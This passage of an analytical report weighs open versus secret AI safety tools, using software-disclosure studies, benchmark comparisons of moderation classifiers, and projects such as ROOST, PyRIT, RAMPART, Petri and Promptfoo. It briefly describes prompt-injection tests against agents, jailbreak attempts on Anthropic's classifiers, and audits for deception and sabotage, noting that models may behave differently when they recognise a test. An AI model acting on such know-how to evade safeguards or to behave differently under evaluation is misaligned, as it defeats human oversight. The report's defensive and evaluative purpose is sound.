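- Who patches. A vendor that has promised perfect protection may prefer to keep quiet about a flaw. Anderson's team once gave a vendor advance notice before publishing, and the vendor spent the whole period arguing about which department was to blame.
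- How fast the patch reaches users. IBM used to fix mainframe bugs the eighth time somebody reported them. Customers delay too, because an update can stop a critical system from working.
- Whether the flaws are related. Banks used special processors to protect cash-machine PINs for about 20 years, and few outsiders paid attention to the obscure designs. After researchers published the first attacks in late 2000, others soon found many more, and the technology became largely ineffective.
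- How many rare flaws there are. If a system has a million bugs that each take a billion hours to find, an attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one of them. A defender who works for a million hours will find about 1,000 bugs, which leaves a one-in-a-thousand chance of having fixed the one that the attacker uses.

That last condition led the researcher Eric Rescorla to conclude, as Anderson reports, that disclosure could do more harm than good. If flaws are plentiful and independent, fixing one hardly makes the software harder to attack, while announcing it makes every unpatched copy easy to attack. The argument depends on attackers being unlikely to find the same flaw by themselves. Andy Ozment studied the operating system OpenBSD and found that different people did discover some of the same flaws. This favours disclosure, because a secret flaw may not stay secret.

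### What the records of open and closed software show

In *Is Open Source Security a Myth?*, Schryen (2011) compared eight open-source and nine closed-source software packages, all widely used, including browsers, email programs, web servers, office software, operating systems and databases. He took the vulnerabilities recorded in a US government database up to January 2009, checked by hand which versions they affected, and looked for a patch for each one. The figures below are medians across the packages.

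| | Open | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Severity of published vulnerabilities (0 to 10) | 5.7 | 6.8 |
| Share that are highly severe | 30% | 46% |
| Share with no patch | 18% | 30% |

The open packages look better in every row, but Schryen concludes that the two groups do not differ significantly. For the share of highly severe vulnerabilities, a difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time if the groups were alike. With only 17 packages, a real difference could easily fail to reach the usual 5% standard, so his result is weak evidence that openness makes no difference.

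Most of closed software's apparent disadvantage in patching comes from some Microsoft products. Microsoft made six of the nine closed packages. It left 66% of the vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7 unpatched, but only 4% of those in Office 2003. Apple left 7% unpatched in Mac OS X and Oracle left 13% in its database, both better than the typical open package. None of the open packages had a record as bad as Microsoft's worst, which may be the study's strongest evidence for openness.

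In 12 of the 17 packages, people kept publishing new vulnerabilities at a steady rate, so years of fixes had not made new ones noticeably rarer, whether the source code was open or closed. Schryen's data cover only published flaws, and the disclosure dates were too unreliable for him to measure how long patches took.

Google's Project Zero, a team that finds flaws in other companies' products as well as Google's, has better dates because it makes the reports itself. Schoen (2022) published its records for 376 flaws reported between 2019 and 2021. Linux developers fixed theirs in 25 days on average, Apple in 69 and Microsoft in 83. Comparisons of similar products, however, show no clear advantage for open code. Apple's closed iPhone system took 70 days, and Samsung's and Google's versions of Android, which has a largely open base, both took 72. Among browsers whose core code is open, Chrome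 took 30 days and Apple's WebKit took 73. Schoen suspects that release schedules explain much of the variation, since Microsoft normally ships fixes once a month. He also warns that the samples are small and that his team's choice of targets can affect the averages.

The browser records also show a risk that only open projects face: anyone who reads the public code can find a fix and work out the flaw before users receive the update. Chrome's developers put a fix into the public code after about 5 days but took another 25 to send it to users. For WebKit, the second stage took 61 days. Firefox's developers hold back security fixes from the public code to shorten this period. An open project may therefore have good reason to delay publishing its security fixes.

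More recent research has focused on open software, where the history of each repair is public. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) puts the median time to write a patch at 34 days, not counting the time users take to install it. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) reviews earlier studies whose results vary widely. In one, 26% of more than 3,000 vulnerabilities had no patch 30 days after disclosure. Another covered 1,396 reports about Python packages and found that maintainers fixed 41% of the vulnerabilities only after public disclosure, with a median delay of two months. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) finds that vulnerabilities are persisting longer even where a larger community takes part, though some of its records date the fix before the disclosure that should have prompted it. These studies give little support to the idea that publication alone brings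 quick repairs, but they don't include closed software, so they can't show that it does better.

The best evidence that openness helps attackers comes from records of attacks. Sam Ransbotham of Boston College matched 400 million alerts from intrusion-detection systems, which watch networks for signs of attack, with details of the software and flaws involved. *Open-Source Could Mean an Open Door for Hackers* (HITBSecNews, 2010) reports that the alerts covered two years. According to LinuxInsider, he found that attackers were more likely to exploit flaws in open-source software, did so sooner, and made more attempts. In *Open Source Not Exploited More Often* (2010), a security practitioner who signs himself dave objected that the conclusions needed much more analysis and that better analysis would probably contradict them. The alerts also count attempts, many of which fail. Still, the finding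 is compatible with Schryen's, because open and closed programs could have equally serious flaws even if attackers exploit the open ones sooner.

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) suggests that comparing open and closed software may miss the main causes of how soon vulnerabilities are found. The study used up to a decade of data on popular open and closed programs to measure the time from a version's release to the disclosure of its first few vulnerabilities. That time depended much more on circumstances outside the software than on the software's own properties. On this evidence, a buyer learns more from a vendor's record of repairs than from whether its code is public.

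### What carries over to AI

The scanners and evaluation environments described earlier are ordinary software, so these findings apply to their code fairly directly. François and colleagues extend the findings to AI safety tools in general. They cite the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which reports a consensus among security specialists that open security tools help defenders more than adversaries, who will often obtain such tools anyway. That reasoning works well for a scanner, which a competent attacker could write, but less well for a firm's own classifier, which an attacker may be unable to obtain unless the firm releases it.

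Classifiers can also be harder to repair than ordinary software. A reader who finds a bug in a program can often point to the faulty line and send a correction. A classifier that misses dangerous requests in a particular style may have no faulty line, because its behaviour comes from millions or billions of parameters. Its maker can retrain it on new examples, but this may only partly remove the weakness and may cause false positives elsewhere. Anderson's theorem depends on weaknesses being repaired. If nobody can fix a weakness, publication lets attackers find it *λ* times sooner, and the extra testing doesn't make the classifier more reliable. Outside testers would still help users, who could add a second safeguard or stop trusting the classifier with those requests. The difficulty of repair favours secrecy more for classifiers than for code, by an amount that depends on how many weaknesses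 retraining can remove.

Attackers can practice attacks on a published safeguard without the provider noticing, so *λ* for AI tools depends on how closely the provider monitors its service as well as on what attackers can read. The estimate of 3 to 5 for ordinary software could be much too low for a classifier whose owner monitors every query, and too high for a hosted classifier that anyone can query without limit.

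A maker cannot recall released weights, just as it cannot recall released programs, and old copies of both stay in use for years. But it can replace the version on its own service. An old copy then helps an attacker only to the extent that the new version has the same weaknesses, and the new version probably has many of them if the maker only added a few examples and retrained. Timing matters because a firm can publish a secret tool later but cannot make a published one secret again.

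Developers train models on text from the internet, so published test questions can end up in the training data. A model trained on the answers may score well without having become any safer or more capable, and the test cannot be patched as software can. In Kerckhoffs's terms, the questions resemble the key and the scoring code resembles the cipher. An evaluator can publish the code and some sample questions, keep the live ones private, and replace them if they leak. However, outsiders then cannot check the live questions for mistakes.

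In the Tech Policy Press opinion piece *ROOST Reminds Us Why Open Source Tools Matter* (2025), Khan applies the "many eyes" argument to shared safety tools, but adds that widely used components can become a weakness if nobody maintains them. The number of readers is an especially poor measure of how well a safety classifier has been checked, because few volunteers have the labelled data and computing power to test one properly. A handful of well-equipped testers could do more to improve it than thousands of people who download it.

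### Partial release: the 0DIN scanner

Mozilla's 0DIN scanner is an example of a compromise between sharing and secrecy. Mozilla gives away the code with 179 community probes, which cover 35 families of vulnerability. At launch it also gave away six probes from its bug bounty, a programme that pays outside researchers for new ways of breaking AI systems. All six techniques had worked on AI systems in real use. The paid edition has nearly 500 undisclosed probes from the same programme, or about 80 for each one given away at launch.

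This arrangement follows Kerckhoffs's advice quite well. The scanner's code is open, so anyone can check how it works. Only individual findings are secret, and Mozilla can replace them as researchers send in new ones. The paid edition also earns Mozilla an income without closing the scanner.

But every paying customer can use the secret probes, so one careless customer could leak them. Organisations that cannot pay also get no warning of attacks that may already be in circulation, and Mozilla has a financial reason to keep probes in the paid set for longer. It promises to add probes to the free library as it discloses new vulnerabilities, but its announcement sets no deadline. As with published test questions, a developer can also train a model to resist the particular attacks in the free set, so a good result there may be weak evidence that the model will resist the next attack.

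Project Zero handles the same conflict with a deadline. Vendors get 90 days to ship a fix, plus 14 more if they confirm that one is coming, and after that the team may publish the flaw. By the time Schoen wrote, vendors had fixed 93% of the 376 flaws, and only one fix in 2021 missed the extended deadline. He cautions that the threat of publication may make vendors treat his team's reports with unusual urgency. If it does, that is a reason to keep the threat, and Anderson likewise thought that little may get done without it.

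### Which parts to keep secret, and for how long

A maker that follows Kerckhoffs will ask how hard each part of a tool would be to replace after a leak. It also has to ask what outsiders could do with that part. Together, these questions suggest that the case for secrecy differs between parts of the same tool.

| Part | Case for secrecy | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Weak | Only until a security fix reaches users |
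| Policies | Weak for the main rules, stronger for lists of specific signals | While the signals still work |
| Weights | Moderate, and stronger if retraining cannot remove known weaknesses | Until other safeguards can cope with attackers who have a copy |
| Thresholds | Fairly strong | While in use |
| Test items | Strong | Until the evaluator retires them |
| Fresh findings | Strong at first | Until a fix is in place, with a fixed limit |

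People need to know a platform's main rules to follow them or appeal against a decision, so a secret policy harms users even if it slows down abusers. A threshold, the score at which a classifier blocks something, is close to an ideal key because the operator can change it in minutes. Each user of an open-weight classifier can set a private threshold, but this gives limited protection because a request that scores very low will get past any sensible setting. Deciding whether to release the weights is hardest. They are expensive to replace, so it is risky to depend on keeping them secret, but releasing them is irreversible. An unsure firm could first let outside testers examine the weights under contract, then release them if the testers find that retraining can fix most of the weaknesses.

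A 90-day disclosure deadline is a reasonable starting point for newly found flaws because software vendors have usually met it. No comparable record exists for how long AI developers need to retrain a classifier and check that it has improved. A deadline is also less useful when no fix is possible, because publishing a working attack then helps attackers without prompting a repair. In that case, the tool's maker can keep working examples private but publish what kinds of request the tool misses and how often, so that users know when to add another safeguard.

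## Side-by-side tests of open and closed safety classifiers

A closed classifier gives its owner a safety advantage only if it outperforms the classifiers that rivals can download or rent. Several teams have tested open and closed classifiers, some on the same data.

### Recall, precision and false positives

Suppose a platform handles a million messages and 1,000 of them are harmful. Its classifier catches 900 of these, so its recall, the share of harmful items it catches, is 90%. Its false positive rate is only 1%, but that still produces 9,990 false alarms on the 999,000 harmless messages. Moderators therefore receive 10,890 flags, of which 900 are right, so the classifier's precision, the share of flags that are right, is about 8%.

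If a moderator spends a minute on each flag, the review takes about 180 hours, nearly all of it on harmless messages. For half the flags to be correct without any loss of recall, the platform would need a false positive rate of 0.09%.

Test sets usually contain a much larger share of harmful items than real traffic does, which inflates precision. On a set that is half harmful, the same classifier has a precision of 99%. Many researchers report an F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). This classifier's F1 is 94% on the half-harmful set and 15% on the platform. Recall and the false positive rate carry over to real traffic better than precision or F1 if the test items resemble real messages.

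### OpenAI's private tool and its open-weight counterpart

OpenAI used the same method for its in-house Safety Reasoner and the open-weight gpt-oss-safeguard, so comparing the two gives some idea of what the company did not release. A developer gives gpt-oss-safeguard a written policy and a piece of content. The model reasons about how the policy applies, then returns a label and its reasoning. A gaming forum, for example, could write a rule about posts that discuss cheating and change it the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI taught Safety Reasoner this skill by giving it policies to apply and rewarding judgments that matched those of human experts.

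The results depend partly on how well the developer writes the policy. According to OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which ROOST helped to write, a policy should contain instructions, definitions, criteria and borderline examples. Early tests suggest that a policy should be 400 to 600 tokens long, or a few hundred words. The model can apply several policies at once, but each additional policy makes it slightly less accurate.

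The scores below come from OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025). OpenAI made the two safeguard models by training the two gpt-oss models further. Gpt-5-thinking is a larger general model.

| | Internal test, several policies at once (accuracy) | OpenAI's 2022 moderation set (F1) | ToxicChat (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Reasoner (private) | 52.2% | 82.8% | 81.3% |
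| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 82.9% | 79.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 43.6% | 82.9% | 79.9% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 43.2% | 79.8% | 81.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 32.5% | 80.4% | 76.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 32.1% | 78.7% | 75.9% |

The internal test gives a model credit for an item only if its labels are right under every policy. OpenAI doesn't give the number of policies. If there were five and the errors were independent, Safety Reasoner's 52.2% would mean it was right about 88% of the time on each policy, and the larger safeguard model's 46.3% would mean about 86%. The private tool's six-point lead could therefore come from a fairly small difference in accuracy on each policy.

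Safety Reasoner's lead shrinks to two points or less on the two public sets. It is slightly ahead on ToxicChat, which consists of real queries to a chatbot, and the two tools are level on the 2022 set. Perhaps the public sets are too easy to distinguish between good classifiers. Or Safety Reasoner may have learned how OpenAI's experts interpret the company's policies, which would help OpenAI but be much less useful to a rival with different rules. We can't tell which explanation is right from the scores alone. The scores also don't include false positive rates, so a platform cannot use them to estimate how many false alarms it would get.

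OpenAI has found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and it suggests training one for more complex risks. Safety reasoning also takes a lot of computing power, as much as 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. To reduce this, OpenAI runs small, fast classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they flag. Sometimes it also runs Safety Reasoner in the background so that users don't have to wait. A firm that downloads gpt-oss-safeguard gets the reasoning model but has to find or train the first-stage classifiers itself.

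### Five hosted services on the same data

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) is the largest of these comparisons, with more than five million queries to five hosted services between March and August 2024. It included no open classifiers. It used four English datasets, and the table shows results for two of them. Civil Comments provided 50,000 samples, mostly long comments with explicit hate speech. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) provided 33,000, with more implied insults and stereotypes.

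| | Civil Comments: harmless items flagged | Civil Comments: hateful items missed | SBIC: harmless items flagged | SBIC: hateful items missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
| Microsoft Azure Content Moderator | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32.0% | 42.0% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9.0% | 53.4% |
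| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55.0% |

Google's service missed almost no hate speech in Civil Comments, but only because it also flagged more than half of the harmless comments. *Omni-UBench* (2026), a benchmark for classifiers that handle several kinds of media, found the same problem and warns that a high safety score can come from indiscriminate flagging.

Perspective's results show that a maker's own figures can be accurate but still mislead buyers. Its maker, the Google subsidiary Jigsaw, reports an AUC of 0.97 to 0.99. AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a randomly chosen hateful item above a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Hartmann and colleagues also measured an AUC of 0.97 on Civil Comments, a dataset Jigsaw published. On the other three datasets, it was between 0.70 and 0.83.

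They also measured AUC for eight groups that hate speech often targets. On ToxiGen, a largely machine-written dataset, OpenAI's service was fairly even, ranging from 0.82 for posts about women to 0.93 for posts about disabled people. Amazon's fell to 0.68 for posts about Black people, and Google's fell to 0.49 for posts about Jewish people and 0.41 for posts about disabled people, both worse than guessing. Google's service labelled 385 of 400 posts about Jewish people as toxic, although half were harmless.

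The researchers then swapped single words in otherwise identical sentences to see which ones changed a service's score. Replacing a majority-group word with "gay" raised the hate score, which runs from 0 to 1, by an average of 0.24. A platform that relied on such scores could block posts by many of the people it meant to protect.

The evidence on dialects is more limited. Two of the researchers read samples of the errors, including 928 false positives, and attributed between 1% and 7% of each service's false positives to dialect. These percentages don't measure how often the services wrongly flag harmless messages written in a dialect. Measuring that would require a large set of such messages in each dialect.

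Open classifiers have had many of the same faults as closed ones. Hartmann and colleagues review earlier research in which open models flagged neutral sentences that mentioned women, Jews or Muslims. One such test found fewer faults in Perspective, a hosted service, than in the open models of the time. Newer comparisons are less favourable to hosted services.

### Hosted services beside open classifiers

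*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 24 systems on the same 1,400 requests, of which 1,100 were harmful (100 for each of 11 kinds of harm) and 300 were harmless. None of the three researchers works for a company that sells classifiers. They ran the test five times, and the table gives the average results for nine of the systems. The delays for Qwen3Guard and ShieldGemma exclude network time because the researchers ran those two on a machine they rented.

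| | How users get it | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Seconds per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B, strict setting | Open weights | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.19 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open weights, general model | 93.5% | 0.3% | 0.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Hosted, general model | 92.1% | 0.9% | 1.42 |
| Lakera Guard | Hosted | 89.6% | 20.3% | 0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | Hosted, general model | 89.5% | 0.3% | 1.04 |
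| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | Open weights | 89.0% | 0.0% | 0.51 |
| OpenAI Moderation | Hosted | 74.1% | 2.3% | 0.34 |
| Llama Guard 4 | Open weights | 70.4% | 2.0% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | Open weights | 18.3% | 0.0% | 0.03 |

Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, caught the most, and Google's ShieldGemma caught the least. Anyone can download either one, so a classifier's licence is a poor guide to its quality. Lakera Guard's false positive rate would produce about 200,000 false alarms on a platform with a million messages.

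OpenAI's open-weight classifier also did much better than its free hosted service, catching 89% of the harmful requests against 74%. When Waibl and colleagues tested the classifiers on replies instead of requests, the figures were 90% and 70%. A company's hosted service is therefore weak evidence of how good its best private tools are. The researchers could not test these private tools, because companies that build them for their own models do not offer them separately to outsiders.

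Good open classifiers are cheap to run. At the prices Waibl and colleagues paid, Qwen3Guard would cost about $130 per million requests handled one at a time and about $4 per million in batches. GPT-5.2 would cost about $490. Even $490 is probably much less than a platform would pay moderators to check flags for 180 hours, so most firms should care more about false positives than about the price of running the classifier.

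The test measures false positives only roughly. Qwen3Guard flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, but with so few requests its true false-positive rate could be as high as 1.3%. On the imaginary platform, that could mean anything from no false alarms to about 13,000. The researchers also left out the borderline requests that moderators argue about, and they did not test long conversations or live traffic. Nor did they test the actions of AI agents, which can do harm by running a command that contains no offensive words, so the table is of little help to a firm that wants a classifier for an agent.

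### Languages other than English

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) tested four hosted services and open classifiers on 21,640 samples in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. Native speakers wrote or checked every sample. Scores are the area under the precision–recall curve, which is similar to average precision. A classifier that ranks every harmful item above every harmless one scores 100.

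On requests about general safety topics, the hosted services scored between 79 and 88 in English and between 72 and 79 in the other languages. Qwen3Guard scored 94 in English and 91 in the others. GPT-4o, a closed general model from OpenAI, beat every classifier with 95 and 92. Some open classifiers lost much more outside English, such as the smallest version of PolyGuard, which dropped from 91 to 76. Tamil and Burmese were the hardest languages for the classifiers overall.

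Two features of the test may have favoured the open classifiers. Some hosted services return only a grade such as low, medium or high, which makes it harder to rank items finely. A third of the general samples came from WildGuardMix, a public collection that PolyGuard's makers drew on for their own data, so PolyGuard may have had an advantage on those samples.

All the classifiers did badly on requests for content that promotes things people in a particular country consider wrong. In English, the open ones scored between 41 and 57 and the hosted ones between 30 and 46. Part of the drop comes from the scoring. A random ranking scores about the same as the percentage of harmful items, and the researchers lowered that percentage by counting disputed requests as safe. Their annotators disagreed about what should count as harmful, including whether criticism of Thailand's royal family was safe.

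The open classifier Llama Guard 3 has a good average score, but it mislabelled more than 99% of harmful answers to harmless questions. A firm that used it to check its model's replies could miss almost all harm of that kind.

HaloGuard's developers tested their open-weight classifier on a public set of roughly 29,000 items in 17 languages. In *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), they explain that a classifier can do well in English and much worse in other languages because its training never taught it where to draw the line in those languages. They also think some of the benchmark's labels are wrong. Researchers tend to test what they can run themselves, and 10 of the 11 existing classifiers in *BabelSafe* (2026), another multilingual benchmark, are open. Outsiders may therefore know more about the faults of open classifiers simply because they have tested them more.

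### What Anthropic reports about its private classifiers

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures for a private safeguard, its Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations with its Claude models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the classifiers' training examples from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block.

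In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's researchers reported that the first version of their classifiers increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 refusals in 5,000 conversations sampled from real use. It also added 23.7% to the computing power needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that flags 0.05% of real traffic. It uses a fortieth of the computing power of an intermediate design, which used about 50% more than the first version. If all these figures have the same base, the added computing power has fallen from about 24% to about 1%.

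In more than 1,700 hours of trying to get past the new classifiers, no tester got the model to answer all eight test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. This is good evidence that the safeguard works against skilled people who have limited time. Some of the smaller comparisons are less certain. Testers found 13 serious failures in 695,000 queries to the first version and 2 in 226,000 queries to the intermediate design. If the two were equally strong and the failures were independent, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the newer design about one time in four.

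A refusal rate differs from a false positive rate because it also counts correct refusals. Wrongful refusals therefore cannot exceed 0.05% of traffic, or 500 in a million conversations. If ten of the million conversations were dangerous, at least 490 of the 500 refusals would be wrong. This may be acceptable when the alternative is helping someone build a weapon.

These figures are not directly comparable with Qwen3Guard's, because a classifier that screens only for weapons will flag less traffic than one that also screens for fraud, self-harm and nine other kinds of harm. Outsiders also could not confirm the 0.05% figure with a test as small as the one in *BELLS-O*. They would need to run about 6,000 harmless conversations with none flagged to be reasonably sure that a classifier's false positive rate was below that level.

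### How large the advantage is, and why nobody can rank the tools

For ordinary content moderation, closed classifiers show little or no safety advantage in these tests. If a firm replaced OpenAI's hosted service with Qwen3Guard, its miss rate on the requests in *BELLS-O* would fall from 26% to 5%. The best evidence for an advantage is Safety Reasoner's lead of up to six points over its open-weight counterpart, and that lead is largest on a test OpenAI wrote.

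Narrow, high-stakes filters such as Anthropic's may have a larger advantage. Rivals can copy the general approach, and HaloGuard's developers call their product a constitutional classifier, but it is unknown whether it protects as well as Anthropic's. Anthropic could run a few open classifiers on the same traffic and attacks as its own and publish the results without releasing its classifier or data.

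Safety classifiers can't be ranked cleanly, partly because they enforce different policies. Qwen3Guard has a middle category called "controversial", which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmful. If they had counted it as safe, Qwen3Guard would have caught 82% instead of 95% and dropped from first place to 17th of 24. For general models, instructions matter as much. The researchers gave them all the same short prompt, but in a separate trial, longer prompts made Claude Sonnet 4.6 ten points more accurate, and one of those prompts made GPT-5.2 eight points less accurate. Hartmann and colleagues had to choose which of each service's categories best matched each dataset's definition of hate speech, and a different choice could have changed the ranking.

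Because the test sets are private, outsiders also cannot rerun OpenAI's internal test or sample Anthropic's traffic to look for mistakes that favour the maker. Such mistakes are easy to make. In the first run of *BELLS-O*, a small model from the French company Mistral caught about 97% of the harmful requests, suspiciously more than the others. The researchers had used another Mistral model to write some of the requests. After they had a different model reword those requests, the score fell to 94%.

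Hosted services can also change between tests. Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI did not tell customers about version updates to the services that Hartmann and colleagues tested. The researchers repeated two of their three experiments a few months later and got consistent results, so any changes in that period were probably small. But nobody can retest the 2024 versions once the companies have replaced them.

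A firm choosing a classifier can avoid most of these problems by labelling a few thousand of its own messages under its own policy and running every candidate on them. It can then rerun the hosted classifiers each month. If a service's false positive rate jumps on the same messages, the provider has probably changed the model.

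## Who releases, uses and gains from shared tools

Companies paid to train the open classifiers that did well in these tests, then gave them away. Governments and non-profits have released other kinds of safety tool. There is fairly good public information about who paid for, maintains and runs these tools, but much less about how much harm they prevent.

### How ROOST began

In 2018 Twitter bought Smyte, a start-up that scanned posts for spam and harassment on behalf of companies such as GoFundMe. According to Platformer's *An overdue idea for making the internet safer just got the funding* (2025), Twitter cut those customers off 30 minutes after it announced the purchase. Discord, one of those customers, had to build its own safety software. Clint Smith, its chief legal officer, said that Snap, Reddit and other companies had already built what Discord needed but had all kept it private.

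Juliet Shen, who had led product teams at Snap, Grindr and Google, found the same pattern when she and her colleagues interviewed safety engineers and product managers. Most were frustrated that they had to build crucial tools from scratch at every company. Employers often moved engineers to other work when a tool was only half finished. The interviews are useful evidence of duplicated work, but the interviewers were planning to offer the remedy themselves, and they didn't estimate how much money the duplication wastes.

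ROOST, which Shen joined as head of product, launched in February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris with $27 million from Google, OpenAI, Discord, Roblox and others. It planned to offer tools for finding and reporting child abuse material, classifiers for other harms, and consoles where moderators review posts. Each platform would still write its own rules. Snap and Reddit, the two companies Smith had named, were not among the partners. Neither was Meta, although it had already published Hasher-Matcher-Actioner, a tool that recognises copies of known harmful content. ROOST has since connected that tool to its own review console.

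### Three projects and who runs them

Bertucio, ROOST's chief operating officer, wrote in November 2025 that ROOST and its partners had turned three proprietary products into open-source projects. ROOST's review of that year names Osprey, Coop and gpt-oss-safeguard.

Discord donated Osprey, which receives every login, message or new account as an event and checks it against rules written by the platform's safety staff. A rule might flag any account less than an hour old that has sent the same link to fifty strangers. In Discord's *How ROOST is Advancing Online Safety*, Smith writes that engineers needed months to separate Osprey from the company's internal systems, and that Discord now runs the released version itself, including improvements from outside contributors.

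ROOST bought the technology behind Coop from Cove, a company that sold moderation software. Coop puts flagged posts in a queue, shows the reviewer the surrounding conversation and the user's history, and prepares reports of child abuse material for the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the American clearing house for such reports.

Gpt-oss-safeguard fits Bertucio's description less well, because OpenAI released only a counterpart of its private Safety Reasoner. ROOST's *A new milestone for open source safety infrastructure and transparency* calls the model a permanent resource that nobody can withdraw. That is true of the copies people already have, but a classifier becomes less useful as abusers change their methods, and OpenAI alone decides whether to release a better version. ROOST's role is to run a forum where users compare models, share policies and send complaints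 to the developers.

ROOST controls the official code of Osprey and Coop, and its board appoints the committee that guides their technical direction. The board's co-chairs are Smith and Eli Sugarman of the Hewlett Foundation, and ROOST also lists a child-safety leader from Google and the president of Mozilla as members. Two of the companies that funded ROOST therefore have employees on its board. ROOST points out that anyone who dislikes its decisions can fork the code, which means taking a copy and developing it separately. This limits ROOST's power only if somebody else has the engineers to maintain a fork. Even ROOST was short of engineers. Its May 2026 roadmap, published fifteen months after the launch, reported many outside contributions but said ROOST had not yet hired any full-time engineers for its development team.

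OpenAI has since added written policies for developers who have none of their own to give gpt-oss-safeguard. The policies, released through ROOST and described in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent role-play, and age-restricted goods. Common Sense Media and everyone.ai helped decide what the policies should cover and how to treat borderline cases. OpenAI states that the policies do not reflect the full extent of its internal ones. It also gave no error rates, so developers still have to find out how often the policies block harmless messages from teenagers.

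### Tools from Microsoft, the UK government and Anthropic

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks the company's own systems to find their weaknesses, published a library called PyRIT in 2024. Security staff use it to write attacks that run over several turns of conversation. More than a hundred outsiders have contributed to it, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft open-sources tools for designing and testing AI agents*.

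RAMPART, a newer tool that Microsoft built on PyRIT, turns attacks into routine tests. A developer describes an attack once, for example a hostile instruction inside an email that an AI agent will read. RAMPART then runs the attack every time someone changes the agent's code and reports a pass or a fail. Because an attack may fail on one run and succeed on the next, developers can repeat a test and set the share of runs that must pass. If an attack works 5% of the time, a single run will miss the weakness 95% of the time. A test that requires 20 passes in a row will still miss it 36% of the time, and one that requires 60 will miss it about 5% of the time.

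Ram Shankar Siva Kumar, who founded the red team, told Help Net Security that Microsoft's incident responders once took a reported vulnerability, generated 100 variants of it with RAMPART, and used them to check their fixes. He said this reduced weeks of expert work to hours. This is a single account from the tool's maker, but it describes use in real incident response, and most releases come without that kind of evidence. Microsoft also released Clarity, which questions engineers about a design and records their decisions before they build it. Microsoft staff used both tools internally before the company released them.

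The UK AI Security Institute still updates Inspect frequently. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026), a directory that takes its figures from the code-hosting site GitHub, listed release 0.3.288 on 7 November 2026. A government that tests models from several companies has a practical reason to give its software away, because if the companies and other evaluators write their tests for Inspect, the institute can run those tests without rebuilding them.

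Anthropic launched Petri in October 2025. An "auditor" model invents a situation and plays the people in it, the model under test responds, and a "judge" model scores the transcript for behaviour such as deception or cooperation with harmful requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits* reported that the first tests covered 14 leading models. Anthropic has used Petri in its assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK institute uses it as a major part of its testing for whether models would sabotage AI research.

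Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs*, reported that Anthropic transferred Petri's development in May 2026 to a non-profit that specialises in evaluation. Anthropic said it wanted people across the industry to see the results as neutral. The transfer means that no AI company controls the official code, but it doesn't settle which model acts as judge. A judge model from one company might score that company's other models too favourably. Users can check for this by having judge models from different companies score the same transcripts.

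The third version of Petri came out with the transfer. One of its add-ons, Dish, makes tests more realistic by using the instructions and surrounding software that a model has in a real product. Realism matters because models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Companies will get more from Dish than outsiders, who often cannot obtain that software. Anthropic describes Petri, Inspect and a third tool, Scout, as parts of one set of software for laboratories, researchers and governments, so the risk of a shared scoring bug extends beyond Inspect.

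### What became of Promptfoo

A laboratory can also acquire an open tool that others already rely on. Promptfoo started in 2024 as free software for testing prompts and attacking AI applications, and its developer later sold a commercial edition. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to acquire Promptfoo to expand AI application testing capabilities* (2026) reported in March that OpenAI would buy the company for an undisclosed price. OpenAI (2026) promised to continue the open project while building the technology into Frontier, its platform for businesses that run AI agents.

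OpenAI has kept that promise so far. In April, the project's GitHub page listed Promptfoo as now part of OpenAI and still under the open-source MIT licence. In November, Agent Security Index found the same licence, a release from late October and code changes made the day it checked.

In June OpenAI announced that it was winding down Evals, its own closed, hosted testing product, and recommended Promptfoo, an open tool, instead. The change showed the risk of relying on a hosted tool. OpenAI (2026) told customers how to recreate their tests by hand and warned that some scores might not match the old ones. Developers who had used Promptfoo from the start already had their tests in files on their own machines.

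The purchase still leaves two worries. One is cost. Agent Security Index says the free edition allows 10,000 probes a month, though that limit may predate the purchase. It is generous for a small team, but an open licence covers only the code, so OpenAI doesn't have to provide any service for free.

The other is a conflict of interest, because people use Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's models with those of Anthropic, Google and Meta. The project's page names Anthropic as a user. There is no sign that OpenAI has tilted these comparisons, and anyone could find a biased scoring rule by reading the code. Slow support for a rival's newest model would be harder to recognise as bias. Users could fork Promptfoo in response, but they would have to maintain the fork without the original team, which OpenAI has hired. Anthropic avoided this kind of conflict when it gave Petri away.

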